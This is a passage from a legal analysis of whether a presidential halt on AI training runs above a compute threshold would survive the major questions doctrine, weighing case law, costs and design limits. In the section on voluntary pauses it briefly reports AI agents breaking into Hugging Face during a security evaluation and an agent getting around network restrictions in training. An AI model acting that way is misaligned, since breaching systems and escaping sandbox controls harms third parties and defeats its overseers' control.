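The number of runs affected also depends on what officials count as a run. BIS's proposed rule defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The threshold halt likewise adds later training to pre-training, so even a small update to a model that has already passed 10^26 takes its total further above the threshold. Read literally, the halt would block a short fine-tuning run to repair a security flaw, and it would affect every update to every large model rather than a handful of runs.

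California's legislature dealt with this problem in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the final version would have counted a fine-tuned copy of a large model as a newly covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A similar clause would keep an order narrow, whereas without one officials could widen or narrow the halt by interpreting a single word.

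A threshold can also miss important training. Caputo warned that rules based on the size of pre-training would lose effectiveness as developers found other ways to improve models, such as letting them compute for longer before answering. Counting reinforcement learning solves part of this problem, but a training threshold still leaves out the compute a model uses while serving customers. Compute is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

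These gaps weaken the connection between the order and the danger it addresses, though they don't make the legal question any bigger. A judge might doubt that Congress plainly authorized a measure that stops a harmless run of 2 × 10^26 operations and allows a dangerous one of 9 × 10^25.

### What the voluntary pauses cost

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training in 2026, which gives limited evidence of what a narrow halt would cost. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused its deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic disclosed on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*,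 that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent in a training run got around network restrictions. The company announced a pause in "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

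Neither company published the cost of these pauses, but the August ones seem to have cost little. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after it restarted the delayed run. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the quarter that included its pause, although revenue is a poor measure of the cost of a stop lasting a few weeks, because customers were paying for existing models. The September pause probably cost more, since OpenAI also gave up a product launch.

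Government lawyers would cite the August pauses to show that a frontier developer can stop important training for a while without serious harm. The comparison is only partly fair, because the companies chose when to stop, what to stop and when to start again, and could use the idle chips for something else. An order would take those choices away for six months. The pauses are also better evidence of how a halt would affect a developer in the first weeks than in the fifth month.

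The pauses also show a weakness in using a compute threshold. Both companies said the work they paused in August was reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. An order that counted only pre-training compute would have missed that work. Counting all training compute would have covered much of it, but would also have stopped large runs that neither company considered dangerous.

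### The case that a threshold halt is not major

Government lawyers would probably argue from the limits of the order, step by step:

1. Few companies would have to comply. Five would bear most of the burden, and even BIS's highest estimate was 15, all of them wealthy. In *Utility Air*, the Supreme Court objected to permits for millions of small sources and thought the programs suited "a relative handful of large sources".
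2. The order would block few runs, perhaps two to five if officials excluded small updates. Developers could start as many runs below the threshold as they liked.
3. The order would end after six months, and most of the blocked runs would then start late instead of never. Runs under way could finish, so models already in training could still reach the market.
4. Nobody would lose a product, because existing models would stay in service.

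The cost estimates partly support this argument. Under the middle assumptions used earlier, a six-month general halt would stop about $47 billion of training and leave about $23 billion of computing idle. Under the assumptions most favorable to the government, it would stop about $18 billion of training and leave about $4 billion of computing idle. A threshold halt should cost less under either set of assumptions, because smaller runs could continue.

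A different calculation gives a similar answer. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a run above 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million in 2024. At that price, a run thirty times larger would cost about $3 billion, and five of them about $15 billion. Chips now cost less for the same amount of computing, which lowers the estimate, but the experiments developers run before a large training run raise it.

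These amounts are below the $50 billion in the Supreme Court's eviction case but mostly well above the $1.7 billion a year that President Biden's wage order for federal contractors cost employers. The Tenth Circuit did not consider that order a major question. Sums in between have not been decisive by themselves. In *BST Holdings v. OSHA* (2021), the Fifth Circuit cited nearly $3 billion in compliance costs when it applied the doctrine to OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule, but that rule also covered 84 million workers. A judge who considered only the action taken could therefore reasonably rule for either side.

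### The case that it is major

Developers would first challenge the power the government claimed, because a reading of the DPA that allows this halt would also allow one with a lower threshold or no end date. In *Utility Air*, Scalia objected that the EPA meant to decide "on an ongoing basis" how many small sources to regulate. A compute threshold would invite the same objection, particularly since Biden's order directed Commerce to update the order's threshold regularly.

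The government could reasonably reply that regulators expect a compute threshold to rise, whereas the EPA's number started high and could only come down towards the statute's figures, covering more businesses. Belfield describes the 10^26 threshold as meant to increase over time so that it affects only a small number of systems, and BIS expected its updates to limit how many companies the reporting rule would cover. But these are officials' intentions, and the statute wouldn't require a later president to follow them.

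The number of companies a halt covers can also be misleading. A regulation of five AI developers might matter more to the economy than one of 5,000 restaurants. The few companies that train frontier models account for much of the industry's value, because their new models attract most of the investment and the other AI businesses build on them. Belfield writes that a frontier run can take months and use a large share of a company's computing power.

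This argument is correct about economics, but *Utility Air* weakens it as law. The Court upheld a rule covering sources that produced 83% of the emissions, and it did not count that share against the rule. Concentration of value in a few companies is therefore probably not enough to make a question major. Developers would also need to point to the novelty of the order.

Forbidding training runs would be quite novel, because the only earlier federal rule for runs above 10^26 operations asked companies to describe their runs but let them proceed as planned. The difference between regulating an activity and forbidding it also mattered to the Supreme Court in *West Virginia v. EPA*, where Chief Justice Roberts doubted that the power to make power plants cleaner included the power to make them stop operating.

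*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a milder measure, a licensing system in which developers would need approval at stages that could include training. It finds that the major questions doctrine and other rules of administrative law would require Congress to pass a new statute first. This view deserves some weight because Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous AI and have no reason to exaggerate the obstacles. However, they consider a permanent licensing system, which leaves the government some room to argue that their conclusion doesn't apply to a six-month stop.

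A court would probably treat the threshold halt as a major question if it rested on the DPA's allocation power and followed no particular incident. The amount of money involved would not settle the question, but a judge would find no comparable earlier halt and no limit in the statute's text. This outcome is clearly less likely than for a general halt, and it would be less likely still if the government designed the order well.

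### Which limits would matter most

Making the halt a response to a specific incident would help the government more than any other change. Suppose a model from a very large training run had attacked a power grid, and officials stopped similar runs until they understood why. The DPA's definition of national defense, which Mehra quotes, includes protecting critical infrastructure, and the act counts computer systems as infrastructure if losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security. The President would be claiming a power to respond to an attack on something the act protects, which is much narrower than a power to set the pace of AI development.

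The order would still have to fit the incident. An order covering only models with the same dangerous ability, or only the company involved, would be easier to defend than one covering every training run above 10^26 operations. Mark and Scher also distinguish emergencies from prevention, and suggest that emergency law may let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency.

A national security basis would help the government less than it might hope. Mehra argues that the major questions doctrine is weaker where Congress adds to powers the President already has under the Constitution, as in foreign affairs. Her example is *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on entry to the country without raising a major questions objection. She thinks courts might similarly accept an order requiring AI companies to disclose security weaknesses that foreign adversaries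 could exploit.

That reasoning is much more convincing for disclosure than for a halt. Training a model in Texas is a domestic activity, and in the 2026 tariff case a Supreme Court plurality applied the doctrine even to presidential orders on foreign trade. Mehra also argues that the DPA requires a concrete link to defense, a specific threat and a measure tied to tangible defense needs. A halt could fail the last requirement, since she believes even reporting duties would slow American developers and help China. A president who announced a halt to protect national security would have to explain why delaying American models served that purpose.

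An end date would reduce the cost and would probably help more than a security basis alone. But officials can renew an order, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did with its eviction ban. The end date would help more if the order required a new finding of danger before any renewal, as the FRONTIER Act would for its suspensions, and more still if the President promised to let the halt expire unless Congress acted. He could break the promise, but a judge would at least see that the order was designed to give Congress time to decide.

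A fixed compute threshold would help the government least. Companies would know in advance what they may do, which matters for fairness, but any later order could change the threshold. It would also cover more runs as training compute grows, though the effect would be small over six months. If the government renewed the halt for several years, it would have to keep raising the threshold to keep the halt narrow, and developers would cite each increase as evidence that the President alone decided how much AI training the country could have.
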